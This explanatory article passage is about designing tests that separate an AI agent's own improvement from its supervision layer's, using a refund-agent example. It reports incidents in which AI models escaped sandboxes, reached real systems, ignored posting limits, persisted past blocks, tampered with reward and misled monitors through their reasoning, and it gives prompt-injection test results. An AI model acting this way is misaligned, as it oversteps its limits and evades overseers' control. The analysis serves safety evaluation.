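If both factors change, their effects multiply. Suppose attempted bad refunds fall from 20 to 10 and the share that the layer misses falls from 50% to 20%. The number that get through then falls from 10 to 2, a fivefold reduction, with a factor of 2 due to the agent and a factor of 2.5 due to the layer.

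### The four-cell test

The retailer can separate the two effects by running the old and new agents on the same cases, each with the layer on and off:

| Agent | Layer | Bad refunds paid per 1,000 tasks | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | 20 | How often the old agent makes the mistake, and whether the test reproduces it at all |
| Old | On | 10 | How well supervision worked before retraining |
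| New | Off | 4 | Whether the agent itself has improved |
| New | On | 2.8 | What the retailer can expect in use |

The retailer has to test the new agent with the layer on, because it can't calculate that result from the other three tests. Retraining can change which kinds of mistakes are left, and the layer may catch some kinds more often than others. Suppose half of the old agent's 20 attempts at bad refunds were payments to the wrong card, of which the layer caught nine in ten, and the other half were claims in which the agent mistook disappointment for a fault, of which the layer caught one in ten. If the new agent attempts one wrong payment and three mistaken claims, the layer catches an average of 1.2 of the four, and 2.8 get through. The retailer would have predicted two if it had assumed that the layer still caught half. The layer's catch rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, even though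 the layer hasn't changed and the agent makes far fewer mistakes.

The scaffold and the agent's instructions should be identical in all four tests. If the retailer has also changed the layer, it should test both agents with each version of the layer and without it, which makes six combinations. Any supervisors should see the two agents' proposals in random order, without knowing which agent made each one. Each test should also include valid claims, because an agent that refuses every refund would have an attempt rate of zero.

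The tests with the layer off need a replica of the retailer's systems, with invented customers and a payment tool that moves no money. The replica must be sealed so that the agent can't reach real systems. In 2026, four of Anthropic's Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to an assessment the company published that September. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal for such tests. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an error in the outside test environment had left the connection open.

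The retailer needs two sets of test cases and should report the results separately. Ordinary requests, chosen at random and held out from training, show how often the agent goes wrong in normal use. Cases built from past incidents show whether a known fault is gone. For these, the retailer can use sister tasks that it kept out of training.

Planting unacceptable refunds tests the supervision layer alone, because no agent has to propose them. The retailer should plant the same refunds before and after changing the layer, and mix in acceptable ones to count false alarms.

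### How many runs the test needs

A fall in a rare event takes many runs to detect. Let $p_1$ be the old agent's rate and $p_2$ the new one's. The number of runs needed for each agent is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 2% to 0.4%, the numerator is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0040) and the denominator is 0.016², so *n* is about 720. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when events are this rare, so 850 per agent would be safer. If the retailer expected retraining only to halve the rate, from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 runs per agent.

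With the layer on, the rate falls from 1% to 0.28%, and the same formula gives about 1,900 runs. A good layer therefore makes it harder to tell whether the agent has improved, because it removes most of the events that the retailer wants to count. (If the log also records blocked attempts, the retailer can count those, but a block may change what the agent does next.)

Running the same cases repeatedly provides less information than running the same number of independent cases. If the retailer runs 100 cases ten times each and results for the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs provide only about as much information as 180 independent ones.

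If the new agent makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent runs, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%. If an action would be disastrous even once in 10,000 tasks, the retailer would need about 30,000 runs without it to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

Cases built from incidents need far fewer runs because the fault occurs often in them. If the old agent fails 80% of the time and the new one 30%, around 15 runs of each would usually reveal the difference. But these percentages don't show how often customers would encounter the fault.

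### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI paused its limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, then changed both the model and the safeguards around it. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying to get past it. In one evaluation, it published its results on a public website although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal chat. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it.

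The company made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from these failures, which its earlier tests had missed.
- It worked on the model's tendency to act without permission. For example, it found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained this model to retain them.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
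- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on, and restored limited access. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, access had been back for several weeks. The company had deliberately made the safeguards cautious at first and was still adjusting them to reduce needless interruptions.

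| OpenAI's evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in use | Mainly the model |
| Training to retain instructions kept the model aligned in longer runs | The model |
| The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions in the replays | The safeguards |
| No serious circumvention since access returned | Both together |

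The replay results are encouraging, but OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action each time, partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. OpenAI also judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. Grading by outcome credits the model for the lucky timeout, so a team should also grade what an attempt would have done if it had succeeded.

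Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and reporting the incidents openly, but argued that the central problem remained. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted such actions. Instead, he thought OpenAI mostly caught the attempts and helped the model remember its instructions, neither of which removes the motive to try. He doubted the model had simply forgotten it was not supposed to leave its test environment. He accepted monitoring as one defence among several, but not as a lasting solution for models that keep getting better at evading it.

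OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, and that the retrained model stayed aligned for longer. If so, some of the improvement was in the model. But OpenAI gave no figures for either claim, and the replay kept the safeguards on. Comparing the old and new models without the safeguards, in a sealed environment, would show whether the new one made fewer attempts to get around restrictions. It still wouldn't settle the question of motive, since a model might respect the restrictions it met in training but try to get around unfamiliar ones. Testing it on types of restriction held out from training would check for this.

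### Testing models and monitors separately

Anthropic's September assessment gives figures for both sides. To measure its models, the company built simulated scenarios from its own incidents and others. In one, the model had to find a piece of secret information, but the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Another set consisted of ordinary technical tasks that the model couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, a sealed computing environment. The table shows how often some of the models failed:

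| Model | Severely harmful action in the search task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest of these models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better on the search task than Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst incident, but no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With 150 runs per model, the gap of about ten percentage points between the oldest and newest models could be chance. A new model can therefore appear improved or not depending on which older model it is compared with. The retailer should compare its new agent with both the version it has been using and the best earlier version.

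Anthropic is cautious about the percentages because the software that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour. Also, whenever a model did something severely harmful in the search task, it had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. A refund agent might likewise behave differently if every customer in the replica wrote in the same style, so the retailer should base its invented customers on real customer messages.

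The clearest evidence that training changed a model comes from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained from the same intermediate point. One became the final Mythos 5, and the other received more tasks designed to teach limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic scored both from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, which means explaining away evidence that the model should stop. The average was 5.2 at the point where the versions split, then fell to about 4.1 in the final Mythos 5 and about 2.8 in the version with the additional tasks. Their shared starting point makes this better evidence about training than a comparison of separately developed models.

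Anthropic tried early versions of such tasks before releasing Mythos 5. It left them out of the final model, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. Safety tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the normal variation between training runs. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

To test its monitors, Anthropic ran them on recordings of three of the incidents. The classifier behind auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. Anthropic suggests this last rate was low because the research model's run looked unusually like a legitimate exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. A single catch rate across the three incidents would have hidden these differences.

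A monitor that reviews runs afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The retailer can test for the same weakness by planting each bad refund twice, once with the agent's explanation and once without. If supervisors approve more of the refunds that come with an explanation, the approval screen should show the customer's order and payment card before the explanation.

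Another set of tests comes close to filling all four cells, but with models from different companies instead of an old and a new version. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions, for example on a web page, could make a coding agent do something harmful. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | Without the layer | With the layer |
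|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |

OpenAI's automatic review cut successful attacks by 69%. The attacks rarely succeeded against Anthropic's models even without auto mode, so the test can't show how much auto mode added. The test left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated its review software, so the results don't describe the complete, current products.

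### Comparing supervision in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions of its coding agent from May and June 2026. The sessions had already been flagged by its safety system and came from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

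This comparison is between two ways of approving the agent's actions, so it does not show whether the agent became less likely to attempt harmful ones. Even as evidence about supervision, it has a selection problem, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If each method had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 100 of them, the two would be equally safe. But if the safety system flagged all the harmful sessions, plus enough harmless ones to make about 1,590 with manual approval and 4,170 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The system might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for example, those sessions run longer.

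Users also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Comparisons made after that change may be even harder to interpret, because people who switch back to manual approval will be an unusual group. The retailer could avoid both problems by randomly assigning refunds to two approval methods and auditing a random sample from each, including refunds that nobody flagged.

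### What Anthropic changed after its incidents

An organisation that builds tests from its incidents can easily start with an incomplete list of them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, according to its report a week later. The initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident. The company later scanned about 481 million and found no further case of similar severity.

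Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the supervision layer, the written rules and the training. A new classifier monitors evaluations for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and added a similar classifier there, adapted so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

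The new rules apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Each prompt must specify the permitted targets and actions and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a prompt instead says that the model has no internet access, this can turn out to be false, and the model may then doubt whether the systems it finds are real. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't. A refund test in which the order lookup always fails should therefore let the agent pass the case to a person.

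Anthropic had been trying for months to remove training tasks that rewarded cheating. In April, it froze its training tasks for about a month, flagged over 10% of them as faulty, and fixed those before using them again. Some flawed tasks remained in use, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning. The retailer's supervisors could also wrongly dismiss automatic warnings, so its audits should include dismissed warnings.

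Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks to test whether they could cause serious misbehaviour. In simulations, this model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. In a later simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models did. These results show that faulty training tasks can raise the attempt rate. They don't establish that such tasks caused the real incidents, and Anthropic presents the tasks as only a partial explanation.

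In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases from its evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some also came from internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is fixing or removing training tasks that reward working around a tool's restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. Its blocking tools also stopped every reported case when it retested them.

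That perfect score measures only how the layer performed on cases Anthropic already knew about. To find out whether the additional training works, the company would have to turn off the blocking tools and count how often the new models attempt such actions on unfamiliar websites in a sealed replica. Anthropic is restricting live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.
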